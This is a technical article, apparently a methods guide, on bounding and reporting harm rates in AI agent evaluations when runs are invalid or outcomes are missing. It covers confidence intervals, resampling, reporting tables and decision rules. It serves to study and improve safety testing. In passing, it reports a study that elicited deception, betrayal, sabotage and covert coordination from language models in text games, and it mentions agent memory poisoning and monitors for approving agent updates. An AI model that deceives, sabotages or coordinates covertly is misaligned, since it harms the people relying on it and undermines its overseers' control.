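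In Singh and Srinivasa's 80-run study, the guard combined with the sandbox had 12 planned attack runs, of which nine were valid and none of those was harmful. The lower limit is zero. The upper limit depends heavily on what evaluators do with the three invalid runs:

| Treatment of the three invalid runs | Harmful runs assumed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count as harmless, with chance error | 0 of 12 | 22% |
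| Count as harmful, without chance error | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Drop, with chance error | 0 of 9 | 28% |
| Count as harmful, with chance error | 3 of 12 | 53% |

Only the last row allows for both problems. The limits that include chance error are exact one-sided 95% limits. A lower limit of zero can't be too high, so evaluators can assign the whole 5% chance of error to the upper limit. The usual two-sided 95% interval would be 0% to 57%. The sandbox alone also had a valid-only rate of 0%, but all 12 of its runs were valid, so its upper limit is 22%.

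Outer intervals are often wider than necessary. Qi and Xiong built theirs from Clopper-Pearson limits for up to 11 separate quantities and divided the allowed error among them. In 24,000 simulated datasets, every interval contained the full range it was meant to cover, although the guaranteed rate was only 95%. Missing-outcome bounds require only two limits, so the intervals have less excess width, but they can still be shortened.

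### Covering the rate or the whole region

The agent has a single long-run harm rate, even if nobody can determine where in the region it lies. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, therefore proposed an interval that contains this one value with 95% probability, wherever in the region it is. Earlier intervals, which Imbens and Manski credit to Horowitz and Manski in a 2003 working-paper version, had to contain the whole region.

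A shorter interval is enough to cover the long-run rate because a single value can't be at both ends of a wide region. If the rate is 26%, the upper limit may fall below it, but the lower limit will almost never be above it. The full 5% chance of error can therefore go to the upper limit. An interval for the whole region has to enclose both ends in the same sample.

Let s_L and s_U be the standard errors of the two estimated bounds (the typical size of their chance errors), and let Δ̂ = m/N be the estimated width of the region. The interval runs from

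h/N − C s_L to (h + m)/N + C s_U,

where the critical value C solves

Φ(C + Δ̂/max(s_L, s_U)) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If no run is invalid, Δ̂ is zero and the equation becomes Φ(C) − Φ(−C) = 0.95, which gives the familiar 1.96. As the region gets wider, the first term approaches 1 and C falls to 1.645:

| Width of the region divided by the larger standard error | C |
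|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.3 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 or more | 1.65 or less |

In the 200-run example, the standard errors are √(0.06 × 0.94/200) = 1.7 points and √(0.26 × 0.74/200) = 3.1 points. The region is 20 points wide, more than six times the larger standard error, so C is 1.645 and the interval is 3.2% to 31.1%. Using 1.96 in the same formula gives 2.7% to 32.1%, which covers the whole region. The first interval is about a point and a half narrower, a small difference compared with the 20 points due to missing outcomes.

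The equation matters most when few runs are invalid. Imbens and Manski point out that the simplest version of their interval, which always uses 1.645, does not reliably reach its stated coverage across regions of different widths. Suppose all 200 runs were valid and 12 were harmful. The ordinary interval, which uses 1.96, is 6.6 points wide. If one harmless run had lost its outcome and the evaluators switched to 1.645, the interval would narrow to 6.1 points, and losing data would appear to make the result more precise. The equation instead gives C = 1.84 and a width of 6.8 points, which is slightly wider than the interval with complete data, as it should be.

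Stoye (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Interval Identified Parameters*, notes that it is not clear whether a confidence interval should cover the parameter or the region. An interval for the rate suits a claim about how often the agent causes harm, while one for the region suits a claim about which harm rates would remain possible however many runs the evaluators added. Evaluators should say which they chose, because intervals constructed like 3.2%–31.1% contain the whole region in only about 90% of repeated samples. The choice makes no difference to a claim that the harm rate is below some limit, because only the upper confidence limit matters and a one-sided 95% limit uses a critical value of 1.645 in both cases.

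### Stoye's correction

The critical value C depends on the width of the region, which is estimated. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) starts from a hidden assumption in Imbens and Manski's final result. Their proof requires a superefficient estimate of the width, meaning one whose error shrinks unusually fast when the true width is close to zero. Without it, chance can make a region that is a single point look wide, in which case the equation gives a value near 1.645 and the interval is too short. According to an earlier draft by Stoye, Imbens and Manski's interval is valid under weaker conditions than they had assumed, but it still requires superefficiency.

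The plain bounds on one harm rate meet this condition. Their width is the share of invalid runs, and an estimated share has very little sampling error when the true share is near zero. With one invalid run in 200, the standard error of the width is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 for each bound. Evaluators can therefore use Imbens and Manski's equation for these bounds.

The condition fails when the two bounds come from different sets of runs. In the earlier example, provider A's 100 runs gave a lower bound of 10% and provider B's 100 runs gave an upper bound of 16%. If the evaluators had decided in advance to use those two bounds, the estimated width would be 6 points with a standard error of 4.7 points. That standard error would be about as large even if the true width were zero. Imbens and Manski's equation gives C = 1.65 and an interval of 5% to 22%. If the true width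 is zero, C should be 1.96 and the interval 4% to 23%.

Stoye's interval for such cases treats the region's width as zero when calculating the critical value C, unless the estimated width is clearly above a threshold. This keeps C near 1.96 when the region might be a single point. *Confidence Sets for Some Partially Identified Parameters* offers another interval that does not need a superefficient estimate of the width.

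### Ignorance and uncertainty regions

Biostatisticians have their own names for these ranges. In *Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis* (2006), Vansteelandt and colleagues use "ignorance" for what the missing outcomes leave unknown and "imprecision" for chance error. A region of ignorance contains the estimates from every assumption about the missing data that the analyst is willing to consider. An uncertainty region is larger because it also accounts for chance error.

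An uncertainty region can have strong, pointwise or weak coverage. With strong coverage, it contains the whole region of ignorance in 95% of samples, as the outer interval does. With pointwise coverage, which Imbens and Manski aim for, it contains each value in the region of ignorance in at least 95% of samples. With weak coverage, it contains 95% of the region of ignorance on average.

These terms also apply to a sensitivity analysis, where the analyst considers only some values of p₀. If the analyst assumes that invalid runs in the 200-run example were one to three times as likely to be harmful as valid ones, the region of ignorance is 7.5% to 10.5%. The confidence interval for the valid-only rate is 4.3% to 12.7%. The overall rate equals the valid-only rate when the ratio is one and is 1.4 times that rate when the ratio is three, so the uncertainty region is about 4% to 18% if the share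 of invalid runs is treated as known. Unlike with the worst-case bounds, most of the width of this region comes from chance error, which the range of 7.5% to 10.5% leaves out.

### Both ranges in one study

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) reports both a bootstrap confidence interval and missing-outcome bounds for the same results. Fig is a system that changes the rules, opponents or instructions of text games to elicit a chosen behaviour from a language model. The study tested six behaviours, including deception, betrayal and sabotage, in 204 scenarios. Five models played each scenario three times, for a total of 3,060 episodes. The outcome was whether the model attempted the behaviour. Of these episodes, 373 have no outcome label because of errors, refusals, unfinished games or insufficient evidence.

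For 60 of the scenarios, they also ran a matched control version of the game without the change. This gave 900 planned pairs of episodes, and in 800 of them both episodes have a label.

| | Estimate | 95% bootstrap interval | Missing-label bounds | Rough combined range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 45.2% | 40.5% to 49.7% | 40.6% to 53.8% | 36% to 58% |
| Increase over control | 10.9 points | 4.2 to 18.1 | 1.5 to 16.4 | −5 to +23 |

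The two ranges for the attempt rate start at almost the same figure by coincidence. The bootstrap interval starts at 40.5% because another set of scenarios might have produced fewer attempts. The bounds start at 40.6% because the unlabelled episodes in these scenarios might all contain no attempts.

Gu and colleagues computed the bootstrap interval by repeatedly resampling scenarios with replacement and averaging the available labels. The interval therefore assumes that the missing labels don't distort the average. The bounds don't need that assumption, but they cover only the scheduled episodes and would be the same whether the scenarios were typical or highly unusual.

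The 13.2-point width of the bounds also depends on how the study weights its results. The overall rate gives six behaviours equal weight, so the width is the average of their shares of missing labels, which range from 5.1% for sabotage to 26.7% for covert coordination. Pooling all 3,060 episodes would give a width of 12.2 points. For covert coordination alone, the bounds would be about 27 points wide, while the published confidence interval (5.3% to 22.5%) is about 17 points wide.

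A combined interval must account for chance error in the bounds, so it can't be formed by taking the lowest and highest figures from the two ranges, 40.5% and 53.8%. The last column of the table gives a rough combined interval, which moves each bound outward by half the width of the bootstrap interval. This assumes that the bounds have about as much chance error as the estimate. A proper calculation would recompute both bounds in every bootstrap sample.

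The combined range matters most for the increase over the control games. The bootstrap interval and the bounds are both entirely above zero. Gu and colleagues correctly say that the increase stays positive even if every missing label counts against it, but that statement is about the scheduled pairs. Adding chance error to the worst case extends the range well below zero. So the evidence that Fig's changes would increase attempts in other scenarios depends on some assumption about the missing labels, though perhaps a mild one.

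Some of the runs with missing labels are refusals. If researchers want to know how often models as they stand attempt the behaviour, they could count many of these refusals as "no attempt", which would lower the upper bound.

Even a combined interval does not account for errors in the existing labels. When people checked 57 cases from the existing games, the language model's judgement of the behaviour matched theirs in 49.

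### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated attempts at a task do not change the bounds, which come from simple counts, but they can make the sampling error around each bound much larger.

Suppose the 200 runs are four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. The evaluation then provides about as much information as 80 independent runs, by the approximation given earlier for repeated tasks. Imbens and Manski's interval therefore widens from 3.2%–31.1% to 1.6%–34.1%.

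Attempts at the same task can also be correlated differently for the two bounds. For the lower bound, the correlation depends on how harmful runs cluster within tasks, while for the upper bound it depends on how harmful and invalid runs cluster when counted together. If a task needs more memory than the sandbox has, all four attempts will probably fail. In the extreme case, all four attempts at every task give the same result when invalid runs count as harmful. There are then only 50 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 36%.

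Evaluators can avoid estimating these correlations by resampling whole tasks, as Zhou and colleagues do for their intervals, and calculating both bounds each time:

1. Draw as many tasks as the evaluation has, at random and with replacement, and keep every planned run of each drawn task, including the invalid ones.
2. Compute the lower and upper missing-outcome bounds for the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
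4. Take the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds.

This gives an interval for the whole region. For the harm rate alone, the 5th and 95th percentiles are enough if the region is much wider than the chance error. If several agents attempt the same tasks, each draw should keep all the agents' runs on a task together. Singh and Srinivasa set the same condition for any future resampling of their pilot. Evaluators who resample only the valid runs will get an interval around the valid-only rate, even if they group the runs by task.

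Tasks from a common source may need grouping too. Many of Fig's scenarios are variants of the same game, so Gu and colleagues also resampled whole games, keeping each game's variants together. The interval for the attempt rate hardly changed (40.5% to 49.8%), which suggests that the variants of a game add little correlation in that study.

Resampling fails when every run is valid and harmless, because every draw gives a rate of zero. Evaluators can instead compute an exact limit from the number of tasks. The sandbox alone had no harmful runs in 12, with two attempts at each of six tasks. If the two attempts always agree, there are only six independent results, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 22% to 39%. The difference can be much larger when a few tasks account for many runs. In Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026),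 the upper limit for an event that never occurred in 141 runs is 2.7% if the runs count separately and 29.9% if they count as nine clusters.

Averaging by task can also hide a missing outcome. In Singh and Srinivasa's pilot, one of the two runs of a scenario was lost, and the other was harmless. They report an average over scenarios of 14.3%, compared with 15.4% for the 13 valid runs. The scenario average equals the lower bound, 2/14, because scoring that scenario by its one valid run amounts to assuming that the lost run was also harmless. If the lost run was harmful, the scenario average is 21.4%, which equals the upper bound.

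## Reporting the result and deciding with it

A useful evaluation report lets readers recompute the harm rate under their own assumptions about the invalid runs. For the 200-run example, two short tables are enough. Suppose the runs cover 100 command-line tasks and 100 browser tasks, each attempted once, and the agent's harm rate must stay below 10%.

### A model report

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
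| Quantity measured | Share of runs that would end in harm under deployment limits, with the test equipment working |
| Time limit | Two hours, not disclosed to the agent |
| Planned runs | 200 |
| Valid runs | 160 (12 harmful, 148 harmless) |
| Invalid runs | 40 |
| Retries | None |
| Missing-outcome bounds (not a confidence interval) | 6% to 26% |
| 95% confidence interval, allowing for missing outcomes and chance error | 3.5% to 32.5% |
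| Tipping point for the 10% limit | 8 harmful runs among the 40 invalid ones (2.67 times the rate among valid runs) |
| Result | Of 200 planned runs, 12 were harmful and 40 have no usable outcome, so the harm rate in these runs was between 6% and 26%. The evaluation does not show that the agent is below the 10% limit, because eight harmful runs among those 40 would be enough to reach it. |

| | Command line | Browser | Total |
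|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Harmless | 87 | 61 | 148 |
| Invalid: provider outage before the agent acted | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Invalid: cut off before the deployment time limit | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Invalid: sandbox crash while the agent was changing files | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Missing-outcome bounds | 5% to 13% | 7% to 39% | 6% to 26% |

Without the number of planned runs, a reader who sees a harm rate of 7.5% can't tell whether the evaluators lost 40 runs or none. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), which compares methods of judging agent harm, excludes invalid attempts from its sample. Researchers who exclude invalid attempts should also publish how many there were.

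The counts must all use the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

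Reporting why runs were invalid lets readers make different assumptions about different failures. Splitting the results by configuration shows that browser tasks account for 32 of the 40 invalid runs and that the command-line harm rate was at most 13%. Valid browser runs were harmful about twice as often as valid command-line runs (10.3% against 5.4%), but the bounds overlap, so either configuration could have the higher harm rate.

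Evaluators should also state the time limit and whether the agent knew it. Of the 102 evaluations in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, 90 do not state whether the agent knew its budget.

Counts of zero are worth reporting too. *DEPUTYBENCH* reports no void runs, no infrastructure retries, no blocked runs and ten runs cut short by a limit on tool use. Excluding those ten runs did not change its conclusions.

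Separate labels keep readers from confusing the two ranges, and the tipping point lets them judge the claim for themselves. The plain statement mentions the missing runs because many people will read or quote only that statement.

### Commitments before the first run

Before the first run, evaluators should fix the validity rules, the retry rule, the primary denominator and the share of invalid runs that would make the evaluation inconclusive. Kaur recommends publishing the decision criteria in advance as well, so that developers can't reinterpret a result after seeing it.

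In the example, the evaluators could count a recorded harm whatever happens to the run afterwards, and treat any other run as invalid if an equipment fault prevented a usable outcome. The main analysis would have no retries and a denominator of 200. If the result was inconclusive, the evaluators would be allowed one repair round to replace runs that failed before the agent acted. They would keep every failed attempt on record. Chen and colleagues, who tested the robot-arm agent, also require separate counts of safety stops and of runs that exhausted their resources.

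The acceptable share of invalid runs follows from the harm limit. By Wilson's method, evaluators who plan 200 runs can show with 95% confidence that the long-run harm rate is below 10% only if at most 13 runs are harmful or invalid. If they expect six harmful runs, they can accept seven invalid ones, or 3.5% of the planned runs. In the example, 12 runs were harmful, so only one could be invalid.

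If the share of invalid runs exceeds the maximum allowed, the evaluation should not be used to claim that the agent's harm rate is below the limit, but it can still support a claim that the rate is above it. For example, if the limit is 10% and more than 10% of planned runs are known to be harmful, the rate across all planned runs is above the limit regardless of the outcomes of the invalid runs.

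### What evaluation software records

By default, Inspect aborts the whole evaluation at the first error in a run (which it calls a sample). This protects against missing outcomes but leaves later runs unattempted. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes an option to finish the remaining runs before applying the error threshold.

Evaluators can also set a tolerance for errors, as a share or a count. The example in UK AISI's page on errors uses 10%, which is too generous for a 10% harm limit. Twenty invalid runs out of 200 would put the upper bound on the harm rate at the limit even if the agent caused no recorded harm. The tolerance covers only errors, so unreadable verdicts from a grading model do not count toward it. Inspect reports errors separately from its counts of scored and unscored samples, so the safest way to find m, the number of invalid runs, is to subtract the number of valid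 runs from the number planned.

Inspect retries failed samples only if evaluators enable retries, and it keeps a record of the original errors. UK AISI warns that retries may give inputs that trigger a bug extra chances to succeed, and recommends checking whether the results of retried samples are significantly different. This check can reveal differences between tasks, but it can miss bias within a task. In the earlier retry example, valid first attempts and valid retries had the same expected harm rate, so the check would find no difference even though that rate was far too low.

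When evaluators retry a whole evaluation, Inspect reuses the completed samples and writes a new log without overwriting the old one. Evaluators should publish both logs. UK AISI's *Log Files* advises analysts to check that a log's status is "success" before using it, but a log with that status can still lack outcomes. For instance, if some samples hang repeatedly, evaluators can mark them as errors and finalise the log as a success. An optional cap prevents this when too many samples are unfinished, as after a provider outage.

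Some settings affect which runs appear valid:

- If a provider's content filter stops a response, Inspect by default continues the run and scores whatever the agent produced. Evaluators can choose to treat such stops as errors.
- An ordinary time limit includes time spent waiting for the provider. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a "working limit" that excludes it, so a slow provider doesn't use up the agent's time.
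- Reviewers can change a score after the run. Inspect keeps the original score and can record who changed it and why.

UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists a confidence interval among the built-in metrics, but it describes only the chance error around the valid-only rate.

Other software makes similar distinctions. An NVIDIA tool automatically sorts failures into categories, including one for infrastructure errors. LatticeFlow AI's *Python Scorers* tells evaluators to raise an error when a result can't be determined, because scoring a timeout as zero would bias the metric downwards.

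### Deciding against a harm limit

If the upper bound is below the limit, the agent met the limit in the planned runs. If the lower bound is above the limit, the agent exceeded it. If the limit lies between the bounds, the results don't show whether the agent met it. For a claim about the long-run rate, evaluators should compare the limit with the confidence limits instead of the bounds.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) uses a similar rule for updates to deployed agents. Its monitor approves an update only if the upper confidence limit on harm is at or below the threshold for every group of users. It withholds approval if any group's lower limit is above the threshold, and otherwise returns "cannot determine". The fourth result, "unsupported", is for data collected in a way known to be biased.

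They also prove that forcing a verdict doesn't help. If a safe agent and a harmful one produce the same records, any rule based on those records must approve both with the same probability. If the rule abstains with probability r, its probability of error is at least (1 − r)/2 for at least one of the agents. In the 200-run example, the records fit harm rates of both 6% and 26%, so a rule that always gives a verdict would be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases.

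An undecided result calls for repairing invalid runs or doing new ones. Suppose the evaluators replace the 24 runs that failed before the agent acted, and two of the new runs are harmful. The bounds narrow to 7% and 15%. The evaluators then restore the ten runs that were cut off and let them finish, and one of these is harmful. There are now 15 harmful runs and six invalid ones, all crashes, so the bounds are 7.5% and 10.5%. The verdict for this set of runs now depends on the six crashes. Finding that two of them were harmless would lower the upper bound to 9.5%.

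That would still not establish a long-run rate below 10%, because even with no missing outcomes, 15 harmful runs out of 200 give an upper confidence limit of 11.2%. At the same harm rate, the evaluators would need about 390 valid runs to bring that limit below 10%.

Whether to start with repairs or with more runs depends on the larger source of error. Manski's *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a formula for the midpoint of the bounds. If n runs are valid and r is the share of runs that are valid, its largest mean squared error is

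¼[r²/n + (1 − r)²].

The first term comes from chance and the second from missing outcomes. The square root of their sum gives a typical error of 10.5 percentage points for the 200-run example. Doubling the number of runs reduces this error only to 10.2 points if the same share is invalid, while obtaining an outcome for all 200 runs reduces it to 3.5.

Repeated rounds also make a false pass more likely. An agent whose true harm rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one evaluation, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. Evaluators should therefore limit the number of rounds in advance or use intervals that allow for repeated checks. Behera and Payal divide the allowed error α among G groups and all possible stopping points, so that the check after n outcomes in a group uses α/(G n(n + 1)). This widens the interval. With one group and α = 5%, the margin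 is 19 percentage points on either side after 200 outcomes and 2.4 after 20,000.

The monitor's guarantee also assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. Even in simulations where this was true, the monitor reliably separated safe updates from harmful ones within 20,000 attempted observations in only four of 18 settings. Undecided results can therefore be common when the harm rate is close to the limit or the affected group is rare.

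### When someone has to decide anyway

Sometimes a company has to decide whether to approve an agent before the evaluators can finish the repairs. Under a worst-case rule, the company judges each option by its worst possible result, so it approves the agent only if the upper bound is within the limit. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been.

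Suppose the 10% limit is the point at which the agent's benefits and harms balance. Approving an agent with a true rate of 26% has a regret of 16 points, while rejecting one with a rate of 6% has a regret of 4. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smaller maximum, so it rejects the agent, as the worst-case rule does. Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) derives the same comparison for a clinician choosing between two treatments. With bounds L and U and a limit c, the rule approves if

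U − c ≤ c − L,

which means that the midpoint of the bounds is no higher than the limit.

The rules can disagree when fewer runs are missing. If, of 200 runs, 12 are harmful and 12 are invalid, the bounds are 6% and 12%. The worst-case rule rejects the agent, but minimax regret approves it, because the possible regret is 2 points for approval and 4 for rejection. Weighting the two regrets equally is reasonable if the limit is a true break-even point, but not if it is a legal maximum or if exceeding it could cause irreversible damage. If each point above the limit counts w times as much as a point below it, minimax regret approves this agent only when w is at most 2, and it approaches the worst-case rule as w grows.

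Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) also considers splitting a population between two options instead of choosing one for everyone. In the 200-run example, releasing the agent to a share (c − L)/(U − L) of users, or 20%, minimizes maximum regret. This lowers the maximum regret from 4 points to 3.2, and the limited release could provide new outcome data. But those users might face a harm rate of 26%, so the calculation is a poor guide if a single incident could be catastrophic.

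Both rules are safer than treating the valid-only rate as the true rate. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* shows that if the valid-only rates rank two agents in the wrong order, choosing between the agents by those rates leads to the wrong choice almost every time once the sample is large enough.

### How many runs a safety claim needs

Kaur calculates which claims an evaluation can support if it finds no harm. The calculation compares an unacceptable harm rate, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s. After n harmless runs, the odds that the agent has the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

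[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, Kaur finds that these numbers of harmless runs are enough:

| Claim | Unacceptable rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of safety rise by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An agent at the unacceptable rate would have less than a 5% chance of this result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of safety rise by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
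| Odds of safety rise by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

An evaluation of any size can give an upper confidence limit, though the limit may be very high if the evaluation is small. Kaur chooses among the stronger claims by comparing the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse, and starts with even odds that the model is safe, needs the claim in the last row of the table.

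The calculation assumes that every run has an outcome. Kaur's reporting template has rows for the number of trials and harmful events but none for invalid trials, and a few invalid trials can remove most of the evidence. With 520 harmless runs and an unacceptable rate of 1%, the odds of safety rise by a factor of 13.7. If three of those runs are invalid instead, the factor is 13.5 when the evaluators drop them but only 1.7 if all three were harmful. Adding rows for planned and invalid runs to the template would let readers calculate both factors.

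### Incentives and the cost of a crash

The choice of headline figure determines who benefits when an outcome goes missing. This table shows what happens in the 200-run example if one more valid run loses its outcome:

| Headline figure | A harmful run loses its outcome | A harmless run loses its outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-only rate | Falls from 7.5% to 6.9% | Rises by less than 0.1 points |
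| Invalid runs counted as harmless | Falls from 6% to 5.5% | Stays at 6% |
| Upper bound | Stays at 26% | Rises from 26% to 26.5% |

Under a valid-only rate, a crash barely worsens the developer's result and can hide a harm. This matters even if nobody causes crashes deliberately, because a developer under time pressure has little reason to investigate failures that don't make the agent look worse. Under the upper bound, a lost outcome never improves the result, so the developer has a reason to fix the sandbox and preserve the logs.

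The upper bound instead tempts evaluators to classify doubtful runs as valid and harmless. Fixed validity rules, published logs and a record of score changes make this easier to detect.

One objection to the upper bound is that it penalizes evaluators for poor infrastructure. A small independent group may lose more runs than a large company, so the same agent would look worse in the small group's tests, even if the provider caused every failure. Ranking agents by their upper bounds alone would therefore be unfair.

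The decision rule avoids much of this unfairness because an agent fails only if the lower bound exceeds the limit, however high the upper bound is, and crashes without recorded harm cannot raise the lower bound. The developer may still face a delay caused by someone else's equipment, so the parties should agree in advance who will pay for repairs and reruns.
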